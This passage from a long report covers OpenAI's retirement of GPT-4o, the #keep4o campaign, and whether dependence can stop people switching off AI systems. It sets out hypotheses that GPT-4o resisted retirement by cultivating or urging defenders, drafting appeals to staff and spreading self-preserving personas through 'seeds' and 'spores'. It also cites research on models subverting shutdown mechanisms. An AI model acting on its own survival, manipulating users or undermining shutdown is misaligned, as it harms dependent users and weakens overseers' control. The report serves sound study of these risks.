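The protest fits this second explanation better. If dependence had been fading among the remaining users, the announcement should have caused less distress than the first removal, but it seems to have caused at least as much. Brandon Estrella, a user interviewed by The Wall Street Journal, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He started crying when he heard of the plan and called it "evil". Another interviewee, a former family therapist, feared that removing the model could lead to suicides.

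Post counts exaggerate the difference, though. Altman's promise cut the August protest short after a day, while OpenAI's refusal in February gave people a reason to continue. The hashtag was new in August, and many of the first complaints appeared on Reddit, which Wu did not study. By February the campaign was organised and had more to complain about. Wu also does not report how many accounts posted in each period, so the higher peak may have come from fewer people posting more often.

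The delay probably helped some people. A subscriber who used GPT-4o to draft fiction could try the same prompts on GPT-5.1 and switch when the results were good enough. Users like this would not show up in #keep4o posts. Rerouting may also have driven away some of the most attached users, who would then have dropped out of OpenAI's figure without having adapted.

OpenAI could tell from its records how much the delay achieved. Suppose, for example, that 5% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day in September 2025 and 1% did in January 2026. Most of those who had gone back to the model would have left it within a few months, by choice or out of frustration with the rerouting. If the share had been 1% in both months, the delay would have changed little. The January announcement gives only the final figure, as a share of all users, not just paying ones.

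### The end of GPT-4o in the API

After 13 February, the API was the main way left to use GPT-4o, and OpenAI has been closing that too. The dates below come from the August and November 2026 versions of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of API retirements.

| Version of GPT-4o | OpenAI gave notice | Access ends |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
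| Snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Snapshots of 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

The first of these dates mattered most to people who missed the model. OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest only four days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In March 2025 it had said it planned to turn the improved version then in ChatGPT into a dated snapshot, but Wu found in August 2026 that it had not. The newest snapshot dates from November 2024, so someone who had become attached to GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 could get only an older version through the paid API.

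By November the first snapshot was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI seems to have shut it down on schedule. OpenAI gave six months' notice for that snapshot but only three for the last two, which it will shut down in January. It promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The list doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice, but GPT-4.1 and two smaller models have the same dates, so OpenAI was not singling out GPT-4o.

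Closing the API also affects the copies of GPT-4o that some users made. Quiroz-Gutierrez described people setting up their own version at home, using the API and the original model to train it. Such a copy does not contain GPT-4o's weights, which OpenAI has never released. A copy that sends messages to GPT-4o through the API will stop working on 14 January. So will any fine-tuned version of the model that a customer has trained on OpenAI's service. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to continue after a shutdown date, but private individuals probably could not afford it. A few audio models with GPT-4o in their names will remain available until later in January or February 2027.

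### The campaign after February

The protest declined after the second retirement but did not stop. On 28 February just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to 量子位. They brought placards and hundreds of paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

After OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, campaigners began to ask for less. A petition launched on 2 February had already proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights for non-commercial research, so that others could preserve and study the model. In late July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that would let anyone use them. It argued that release would be safe because OpenAI had assessed GPT-4o in 2024 as a low risk for cybersecurity,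 biological threats and autonomous action. That assessment does not address the harm alleged in the lawsuits. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone could keep a copy and run it without the company's safeguards, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

The coalition also made the more modest request that OpenAI at least promise publicly not to delete the weights if it had not decided whether to release them. In another proposal, published on 7 October, a longtime supporter who posts as BlueBeba asked for the finished model but not the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a dish without demanding the recipe. The campaign was trending on X again that week, shortly before the first snapshot was due to end.

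The petitions were drawing few signatures by October 2026. The main one, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures on 11 October, up from about 21,900 in mid-February, a gain of roughly 250 a month. The petition for open weights had 472. These figures understate how many people still missed GPT-4o, because someone who signed in 2025 could not sign again and others will have seen no point in signing. At least some of the campaigners were still attached to the model after eight months without it in ChatGPT. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to their requests.

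## Whether GPT-4o helped to bring about its own return

Some people who worry about dangerous AI saw the reversal of August 2025 as more than the result of a customer protest. That autumn, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski started an argument about it in *abramdemski's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. He had heard a rumour that someone in a high position had kept their job after developing "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that begin or worsen in long conversations with a chatbot. Echoing the language of the person who told him, he wrote that GPT-4o had resisted shutdown in real life, because "its brainwashed minions succeeded in getting it back online".

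One commenter replied that this conflated two claims. The first was that GPT-4o might have pursued its own survival by acting strategically in many separate conversations. The second was that OpenAI might simply have made the model too flattering, so that people liked it and protested when they lost it, without the model aiming for that. The commenter believed the second and thought most people did too. The commenter warned that if Demski talked as though the first were true, people might not listen when an AI really did try to preserve itself.

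Demski accepted that he had blurred the distinction. He guessed that the story was mostly about sycophancy, but he thought it had shown that an AI can get people to keep it running, whether or not it means to. A later system could do the same by plotting, or just by imitating what it had read about GPT-4o, and someone could deliberately train such a model as a weapon.

### Four explanations

Other commenters thought there were more than two possibilities. One argued that a sycophantic model supports whatever its user wants, so if a user wants it back, it will encourage the campaign and help with it. Another suggested that GPT-4o had tried to prevent its retirement in some conversations, for instance by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers, but not in others. A third suggested that models might "get selected" for the ability to resist shutdown, deliberately or not. More than one of these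 hypotheses could be true.

| Hypothesis | What happened, if it is true | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | GPT-4o pursued its own survival as a goal across many separate conversations | It brings up its survival unprompted, with unconnected users, and steers them towards people who could prevent its retirement |
| By-product of sycophancy | Training made GPT-4o flattering, people became attached, and they protested because they missed it | People protest even if their conversations never touched on retirement, and protest in the same way over other chatbots they like |
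| Active help | In some conversations GPT-4o encouraged protest or wrote appeals, with no goal common to all of them | Appeals in GPT-4o's style, and transcripts in which it suggests or drafts them |
| Selection | Models that attract defenders stay in service longer, whatever they aim at | Across many models, those with defenders outlast similar models without them |

GPT-4o could have followed the same strategy in separate conversations without any communication between them. The same weights produce the answers in every conversation, so a tendency learned in training would appear in all of them. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any model behaves similarly with different users. Better evidence would be a model that raised the subject itself and changed its approach depending on the user. None of the commenters quoted a conversation like that.

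The timing also makes a shared strategy less likely. GPT-4o had no warning of the first retirement, and Altman promised its return about a day later. It could still have been cultivating loyal users as a general precaution, but that would look the same as ordinary sycophancy, which has a known cause in OpenAI's use of people's ratings. Conditions for such a strategy were much better in February 2026, when there was two weeks' notice and an organised campaign, but OpenAI still retired the model.

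The general idea is not far-fetched. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several leading models sometimes subvert a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. However, this behavior doesn't involve winning over users, and it doesn't necessarily reflect a wish to survive.

The by-product hypothesis has the most support. Replika's customers also protested until the company restored an older chatbot, and people gave many reasons for missing GPT-4o in their posts about it. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a LessWrong post from 2026, says GPT-4o seems to have driven more "unhealthy devotion" than any other model. This hypothesis can explain the protest without any contribution from GPT-4o after 7 August, but it doesn't rule one out, and there is some evidence that GPT-4o actively helped.

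### Appeals that GPT-4o may have written

The most direct evidence comes from roon, the OpenAI employee who later called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces two posts that roon wrote on X around 12 August. In one, he said he had received quite a few private messages asking him to bring GPT-4o back, and that many were "clearly written by 4o", which he found "a bit hair raising". In the other, he wrote that strange things were happening on a scale he had not appreciated before OpenAI tried to retire the model.

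Roon had seen the messages, and as an OpenAI employee he should know how its models write. But he gave no count and was apparently judging by style, which is unreliable. OpenAI's other models have some of the same writing habits, and people who spend hours a day with a chatbot may start to write like it.

He also did not say whether the messages arrived before or after 8 August, when Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. Until then, most users who had lost GPT-4o would have had to ask GPT-5 to write their appeals. By 12 August, many subscribers had GPT-4o back and could use it to ask OpenAI to keep it. So GPT-4o may well have written many of the appeals without having much influence on the original decision to bring it back.

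A LessWrong commenter went much further than roon, claiming that the whole campaign was "clearly orchestrated by 4o itself", though across many disconnected conversations. The commenter pointed to 4o's writing style in Reddit complaints and in replies to OpenAI staff on X, and mentioned that somebody was paying for Reddit advertisements for a service to "revive 4o". The commenter admitted that this was unscientific and based partly on the campaign's "vibe". Another commenter asked for links to clear examples.

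Even a letter that GPT-4o certainly wrote would show little about the model's aims, because almost any chatbot will draft a letter asking a company to restore a product if a user requests one. It matters more who had the idea. If a user complained about the retirement and GPT-4o proposed writing to OpenAI's staff, the model contributed an idea the user might not have had, rather than just helping to write a persuasive letter the user had already planned.

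Researchers could test part of this by asking GPT-4o to write an appeal to keep GPT-4o, an appeal to retire it and an appeal to keep a competitor's model. People who don't know the purpose of the study would then rate how persuasive each one is. If GPT-4o favoured its own survival, the appeal to keep it should be rated the most persuasive. Researchers could also tell it about the retirement in the middle of an ordinary conversation and count how often it suggests trying to stop it. However, the two snapshots of GPT-4o still in the API date from 2024, so they may not behave like the version people were defending in August 2025.

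### Personas that asked to be preserved

Another kind of evidence comes from personas that GPT-4o adopted in long conversations. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) manually reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who seemed to have fallen under a chatbot's influence. She found many personas with strikingly similar interests and named them Spiral Personas because they kept returning to the image of a spiral. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, soon after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March.

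Typically, a user reports that their AI has "awakened" and introduces it on Reddit with a long statement written by the AI. Within weeks, the AI is writing most of the account's posts. One Reddit user quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The pair then begins a project, and several common projects aim to help personas survive. Some pairs publish "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it. Others campaign for AI rights. *Parasitic AI* puts the share of cases that reach the project stage at about 30%, while Lopez calls it a very consistent development.

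Lopez wrote that GPT-4o had "inspired a successful campaign to get it back online". At the time she thought the model had found a tactic that worked by luck. A few weeks later she was no longer sure, and added that even if it was luck, "future models will know it works". She did not trace the campaign to any particular persona. Her cases come from Reddit, while the largest studies of Keep4o used posts on X, so the studies can't show how many campaigners had such a persona.

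Lopez's cases are fairly good evidence that GPT-4o sometimes encouraged people to preserve a character, but weaker evidence that it tried to preserve the model itself. She found that users often moved their personas to another company's model, in many cases at the AI's own suggestion. A persona that can be moved depends less on a campaign to save its original model, although Lopez thought GPT-4o sustained these personas more easily than other models did.

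The number of conversations also makes striking examples easy to find. In a footnote, Lopez estimated that GPT-4o had about 15.8 billion conversations between 1 April and 7 August, assuming 190 million daily users, one new conversation each per day and a 65% share for GPT-4o. Even if the model urged users to preserve it only once in every million conversations, that would be 15,800 conversations. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, so her collection can't show whether the true rate was close to one in a million.

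She thought it most likely that the personas' behaviour was mostly "emergently parasitic", meaning that patterns which happened to get people to spread them had spread, usually without malice. She also considered whether the personas might be deliberately using people, or even laying the groundwork for an AI takeover, but thought this less likely. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, noted that discussion of the parasite idea had so far been fairly descriptive and asked what the idea predicts.

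A commenter on Lopez's post thought it left out what the users believed. If they thought they had met a conscious being in trouble, then copying out its messages was a kind of humanitarian aid, which the commenter called misguided altruism. The commenter said that describing this as infection would be like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that many users were also acting out of an inflated sense of self-importance, which the AI had encouraged, and that something can be a parasite even if its host is happy to help.

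### How selection could work without a goal

Selection does not require any model to have intentions. In an example with invented numbers, a company has 100 models with devoted defenders and 100 without. At each review, it retires each undefended model with probability 0.5 and each defended one with probability 0.25, because protests sometimes persuade it to keep a model.

| Reviews completed | Undefended models left | Defended models left | Defended share of survivors |
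|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 60% |
| 2 | 25 | 56 | 69% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 42 | 77% |

After three reviews, 12.5% of the undefended models survive (0.5³) and 42% of the defended ones (0.75³), so about 77% of the survivors have defenders. Each review multiplies the ratio of defended to undefended models by 1.5. If only a tenth of the models had defenders at the start, 27% of the survivors would have them after three reviews.

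The calculation assumes that protest makes retirement less likely. If the company regards intense devotion as a warning sign, the effect reverses. If defended models had a retirement probability of 0.6, they would make up only 34% of the survivors. This reversal may be closer to what happened in February 2026, when people briefed on OpenAI's decision cited harm to users as one reason for it. The calculation also assumes that defenders don't lose interest between reviews and that no new models arrive.

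Real cases so far fit the example poorly. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, restored them within the week and retired all three together in February. GPT-4o had far more vocal defenders but was available for only a few days more than the other two. Perhaps its defenders rescued the others as well, in which case protest can preserve models that nobody is especially attached to. Devotion did not help at Anthropic, which had already shut off access to Claude 3 Sonnet when, according to Platformer, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August 2025 for a funeral for Claude 3. One of them said in a eulogy that "maybe everything I am" came from listening to Claude 3 Sonnet.

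Selection would matter more if developers gave new models the traits that made users defend the old ones. Otherwise it only changes how long existing models last. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* says OpenAI botched the GPT-5 launch in several ways, but agrees that the company reduced sycophancy and received many complaints for it. It quotes a Reddit user who worried OpenAI would conclude that a model's popularity depends largely on sycophancy. A reply predicted that another company would offer the flattering version even if OpenAI did not.

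OpenAI made its newer models warmer but also trained them to discourage emotional reliance, so it kept some of the qualities that had won GPT-4o its defenders and tried to remove others.

If this kind of selection became common, the distinction that started the LessWrong argument would be less useful. One commenter expected it to become a "continuous spectrum" as more of the models in service were there because of protests they had accidentally caused.

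### Whether this makes users into pawns

Talk of brainwashed minions further strained the already bad relations between OpenAI's staff and the campaign. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) reported in November that OpenAI employees were getting threatening messages about the model, many of them apparently AI-generated. The article summarizes a talk show and quotes none of the messages. It attributes the account to Rune Kvist, who works at a different company, and the name may be a mishearing of "roon".

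The campaign in turn accused OpenAI's staff of cruelty. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, the Chinese version of its February 2026 press release, alleges that roon was addressing a visibly distressed user when he wished for the model's death. Wu records that roon later deleted the post. Wu also confirmed that roon worked at OpenAI, using a July 2026 open letter whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

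On LessWrong, one commenter objected that "orchestrated by 4o" made the protesters sound like the model's helpless pawns. The commenter suggested it would be more neutral to say that upset people naturally asked GPT-4o how they might keep it, and that its suggestions then appeared in what they wrote. The commenter thought LessWrong users tended to assume that anyone who badly wanted a model back had fallen for its flattery, without asking whether the model had been valuable to them and its replacement was worse. The commenter cited a study of a companion based on GPT-3, an older and weaker model, as evidence that chatbots can help people. Several users in the study volunteered that the companion had kept them from suicide.

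One commenter also objected to the word "brainwashing", arguing that the idea came out of a panic about cults and communists, and that cults kept very few of the people they recruited. The commenter thought a better comparison was someone who falls in love after years alone and moves to another city. The person they love causes the upheaval but hasn't done anything to their mind. Another commenter was less reassured, because ordinary social conditioning can get nearly a whole society to share one religion.

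The objection to calling users pawns is largely right about the campaign. In Wu's sample, 34% of the posts that defended GPT-4o by appealing to users' rights gave no other reason. A person can hold that view without being attached to the model. Using an AI to write an appeal doesn't make it insincere either, particularly for people who already rely on ChatGPT because they find writing difficult.

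But users can have good reasons for wanting a model back and still have been influenced by it. The influence matters more when they can't check those reasons independently. A woman with dyslexia who used GPT-4o to read labels can judge whether its replacement reads them equally well. Someone who wants the model back because it told them it was conscious and afraid of being shut down has no evidence for this beyond the model's own statements.

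## What the case shows about switching off an AI system that people depend on

Demski worried less about GPT-4o than about later AI systems that might be harder to remove. A common answer is that people can simply turn a dangerous system off. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019) called "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Alan Turing also raised the idea of turning off a machine's power at strategic moments, though he had little faith in it. A colleague of the blogger behind Conscious Entities (2016) said that if computers got cheeky, you could just pull the plug out.

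The objection has three premises: whoever runs the system can turn it off, will decide to do so in time, and will keep it off for as long as the danger lasts.

Russell gives the standard reply that the operator would not be able to switch the system off. A superintelligent system would foresee the attempt and take steps to prevent it, even without any wish to stay alive, because it could not achieve its objective while switched off. Russell compares the hope of switching it off to the hope of beating AlphaGo, a champion Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

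The GPT-4o case does not support this reply. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT twice, each time on the day it chose, and nobody has shown that the model had a plan to survive. The case is evidence about the other two premises, which concern what people decide. Conitzer makes a similar distinction in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). Even if an AI lets people shut it down, Conitzer argues, they must judge correctly that they should and then act on that judgement, and "neither is a given". They may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits.

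Conitzer's main proposal is to give an advanced AI the goal of getting itself switched off, so that it would do so if it ever became powerful enough. But Conitzer also says that its developers might then turn it back on and make the off switch harder to reach.

OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 suggests that an operator may not keep a system off, and its conduct over the following months suggests that an operator may also be slow to withdraw a system it knows is harmful. OpenAI was already responding to the problem by rerouting sensitive messages when Altman acknowledged in late October that GPT-4o had been harming some users, but it didn't withdraw the model from ChatGPT until more than three months after that statement.

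### When an operator would stop

A simple rule describes the operator's decision: switch the system off when the expected harm of continuing, as the operator counts it, is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability *p* that the system is dangerous. If it is, running it for another year will do harm worth *H*, but the operator counts only a share *w* of that harm. Stopping costs *C*. The operator then switches off when

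*p* × *w* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*w* × *H*).

The right-hand side of the second version is how sure the operator has to be that the system is dangerous before stopping it.

The numbers in this example are invented. If the system is dangerous, running it for another year does $1 billion of harm. Stopping costs the operator $50 million if few people depend on the system and $200 million if many do, because they cancel other services or demand compensation. The operator may count all of the harm, or only the 40% that it expects to pay for through lawsuits and lost business. The other 60% falls on users, their families and strangers.

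The operator initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 49. Each month's reports double those odds if the evidence is clear, but multiply them by only 1.5 if it is ambiguous.

| Cost of stopping | Share of harm counted | How sure the operator must be | Stops, with clear evidence | Stops, with ambiguous evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% | 5% | Month 2 | Month 3 |
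| $50 million | 40% | 12.5% | Month 3 | Month 5 |
| $200 million | 100% | 20% | Month 4 | Month 7 |
| $200 million | 40% | 50% | Month 6 | Month 10 |

Dependence makes the operator wait until it is four times as sure before switching the system off, and undercounting the harm multiplies the required certainty by another 2.5. Ambiguous evidence delays the operator in the top row by one month and the operator in the bottom row by four. If the system is dangerous and the evidence is ambiguous, the operator in the bottom row lets it run seven months longer than the one in the top row, and the extra months cause about $580 million of additional harm.

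*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts blog essay from the weeks after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, gives a reason to expect people to undercount the benefit of a shutdown. Shutting down an AI hurts many identifiable people, such as shareholders, employees and customers. The benefit is a lower chance of an unknown disaster, spread over everyone on Earth, so few people will press for a shutdown.

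Waiting can be reasonable when harm builds up slowly, because an operator can learn a lot in a month while little harm is done. But if the harm could come suddenly, conclusive evidence may arrive too late. Second Thoughts gives the example of NASA's Artemis I rocket, which managers left on the launch pad as a hurricane approached because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. They kept convincing themselves that the forecast was acceptable until there was no time left to move it.

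The decision to stop a system may become harder to defend after the operator has carried it out, because people who miss the system keep complaining while the system no longer produces new evidence of danger. Second Thoughts makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger. If NASA had postponed the 1986 launch because of the cold, no explosion would have proved that the postponement was right.

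The rule fits both of OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company said it removed the model to simplify the product, a small benefit to weigh against angering subscribers. By February fewer people used GPT-4o, so fewer would be upset if it was retired, and the lawsuits had made it more likely that OpenAI would have to pay for harm to others. But the rule is loose enough to fit many decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much weight it would have given each side.

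### The argument for a strong lesson

A strong reading of the GPT-4o case is that people's dependence on a dangerous AI system will often keep it running. The best argument for this reading is that GPT-4o should have been easy to remove. The model had no known plan to survive, and OpenAI chose to withdraw it and gave everyone a replacement it considered better. Only a small share of users are known to have protested, yet the company gave way within about a day.

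A system more useful than GPT-4o would have more defenders, many of them with more influence than someone posting under a hashtag. A more persuasive system could also help them make their case. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to switch off. People who would lose a livelihood, or even just a comfort, have a reason to resist a shutdown. The essay therefore asks which "we" intends to unplug the system.

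Second Thoughts compares shutting down an AI that is deeply integrated into the economy to shutting off the internet. Aguirre similarly warns on a campaign website that people may someday be no more able to turn off their AI systems than to turn off social media.

Some writers saw a precedent in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The board had the formal power to remove him, but he was soon chief executive again after staff threatened to leave. *Why can't you just turn it off?*, a LessWrong post about the episode, gives the answer "People won't want to turn it off". Senior employees also had money at stake. According to Second Thoughts, they had been about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. The comparison with GPT-4o is loose, because the board was removing a person, not a model. Second Thoughts also quotes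 the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded that the dispute was about control over Altman and not about safety. Still, the episode shows that people with formal authority to stop something may be unable to make their decision last.

It is uncertain whether a more widely used system would be harder to switch off than GPT-4o, because a system with more users can also do more harm. Under the decision rule, if the loss from stopping and the harm the system does both double, the operator's threshold for stopping stays the same. Dependence delays a shutdown only if the loss from stopping grows faster than the harm the operator counts. A larger number of people defending the system is not enough to show this, but it could well happen, since customers who build their work around a system have more to lose with each year they use it.

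### The argument against

Nobody had declared an emergency in August 2025, and the promise of a simpler product gave users little reason to accept the loss. A reader of the Second Thoughts essay argued similarly that the board had support until people realised there was no real reason for the dismissal. The reader concluded that switching off an AI would work, "but you better have an actual reason to do it".

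OpenAI could also restore GPT-4o easily, because it was still running the model for developers and already had a setting that let business customers use older models. The same protest might have failed if the company had believed that restoring the model would endanger many people.

OpenAI never lost the ability to switch off GPT-4o. It decided which customers got the model back and which messages the model could answer, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, despite a protest that seems to have been larger than the first.

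These objections refute the claim that determined users can force a company to keep a model. They are less reassuring about cases where the danger is real but disputed. The harms that people attribute to GPT-4o came to light as separate tragedies and small percentages, and no single event gave the company the kind of "actual reason" that everybody would have accepted.

Other cases show that developers can withdraw a system quickly in response to a safety problem or a government order. In April 2025 OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after finishing the release, and did not bring that version back. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because the US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals.

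Even a widely used model can disappear at once, without a convincing public reason, if its operator has no legal choice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic announced its compliance the same day and did not have to persuade its customers that the order was right. It believed the government had found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that this did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

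That short stop ended on 1 July, when Anthropic restored access, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted its controls after the company had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI restored GPT-4o without claiming to have made it safer.

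Neither withdrawal is a strong test of whether users' dependence can prevent a system from being switched off, because users had close substitutes. After the April rollback, they still had the previous version of GPT-4o. In June 2026, Anthropic's other models remained available. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), a notice from the software company Cosmic to its customers, describes how some of the customers' automated work switched to another Claude model, Opus 4.8, during the withdrawal.

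### Whether work or affection is the larger obstacle

Most of the attention in the GPT-4o case went to people who loved the model. *Can't we just unplug it?* expects pressure against switching off AI systems to come perhaps as much from emotional dependence and misplaced concern for the systems' welfare as from economic dependence. It therefore sees large risks in letting people perceive AI systems as pets, friends or partners.

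Naito compared four changes to AI products and found that people reacted with something like grief when they lost a companion-like chatbot, as with Replika and GPT-4o. When the image generator Stable Diffusion added safety filters, or OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, users complained mainly about performance, cost or creative restrictions. Naito expects robots that inspire similar attachment to make intervention even harder. But Naito chose the four cases as illustrations, and the loudest reaction may not be the one that does most to prevent a shutdown.

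The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best-documented case of practical dependence making it harder to stop using an AI system. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon depended on Claude most heavily, and according to PBS, President Trump gave it six months to stop because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, while he told most other agencies to stop immediately.

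In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's products after the six months. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), staff had used Claude to write software and search large data sets, and some were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still building automated work with it. One official said some people had gone back to doing Claude's tasks by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

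This last response shows how expecting a reversal can make a system harder to switch off. People who think they will soon get a system back have little reason to rebuild their work without it. Because OpenAI reversed its decision quickly in August 2025, some GPT-4o users may have expected it to do so again, although the company had warned them that the model might not stay.

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called it simple to swap one model for another. But each integration needed separate work, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, warned that experienced users had learned Claude's typical mistakes, so for a while they might look for those and miss the different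 mistakes of its successor. Stopping a system that people rely on can therefore create new risks, which a careful operator would have to take into account.

Some of the dependence was operational. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran after the blacklisting. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon official in charge of AI expected to need over a month just to begin moving those operations to another model.

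Even so, the removal succeeded. A contractor had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. By 10 September, about six months after Hegseth's decision, the under secretary of defense Emil Michael said that the transition was about 90% complete and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to present the change as a success.

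The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Anthropic's products by about five weeks because Claude was built into several systems. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using the products, after planning to remove them all by the end of August. Anthropic had challenged the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it in late September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

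The Pentagon was a customer ending its own use of Claude over a dispute about contract terms, not an operator shutting down a malfunctioning model. People might have moved faster if they had thought the model was dangerous. But the case does show that people who depend on a model as a tool can resist its removal in ways that petitioners can't. Those who had to carry out the Pentagon's order often relied on Claude themselves, so they could slow the removal from inside, whereas GPT-4o's admirers could only try to persuade OpenAI.

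Practical dependence is probably the larger obstacle to switching off an AI system quickly. Emotional attachment may be the larger obstacle to keeping it off, because nothing else counts as a replacement for a particular companion. Pentagon staff could rebuild their work around another model in a few months, but some GPT-4o users were still campaigning eight months after its second removal. These conclusions rest on very few cases, and many GPT-4o users were dependent in both ways.

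Businesses and public services may depend on AI in ways that no withdrawal has yet tested. During the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quoted a warning that the suspension could have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks in Britain and Europe. In all of these cases, people could move to another capable model. If a danger affected every comparable model at once, they would have to use much weaker tools or do the work manually.

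Conscious Entities illustrated this problem in 2016 with a computer that runs air traffic control. Anyone who unplugs it may have to get all the planes down with pencil and paper. The blogger proposed keeping simpler backup systems and making sure people could still operate important equipment by hand. Second Thoughts would go further and keep any AI that people might need to shut down out of critical systems. Michael similarly called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Such precautions, taken before anyone has to decide whether to shut a system down, make doing so less disruptive.

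### What would support the strong lesson

If dependence often keeps dangerous systems running, there should be cases where an operator declares a model unsafe, withdraws it, and then restores it under pressure without fixing the problem. GPT-4o is not such a case, because OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for first removing it. Nor are Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned after new safeguards were added. Replika's partial reversal in 2023 comes closer, because a regulator's concerns had prompted the original change. OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive messages is evidence against the idea, because the company kept that safety measure despite the protest.

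An observer should also expect heavily dependent users to get longer deadlines and more exemptions than others. The Pentagon's six months fit this prediction. But a sensible government would also allow a longer deadline where an abrupt stop could cause deaths, so a longer deadline supports the strong lesson only if the system is doing serious harm in the meantime.

A fairer test would compare models with similar numbers of users and similar evidence of harm, but different degrees of dependence. If dependence makes a model harder to retire, the models that people depend on more should stay in service longer after the first serious warning. GPT-4o alone can't provide this comparison, because the number of users, the quality of the substitutes and the evidence of harm all changed between its two retirements.

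An operator that fears its users' reaction may never announce a withdrawal, so public records of stops and reversals would omit the cases in which dependence had the greatest effect. Internal documents could reveal them. The insiders' account of the second retirement does not establish when OpenAI's officials first concluded that GPT-4o's potential for harm was hard to contain. If the lawsuits produce documents showing that OpenAI had reached this view by August 2025 and restored the model anyway because subscribers were angry, the strong lesson would have much better support.

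## How developers now retire models

Since August 2025, developers have adopted several practices that address complaints from GPT-4o users. They announce retirements in advance, keep some old models available for a while, and let people adjust the personality of new models. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of its old models, and Keep4o supporters want OpenAI to go further by publishing GPT-4o's weights. Some of these measures make it easier to retire a model, but others could make it harder.

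### Advance notice

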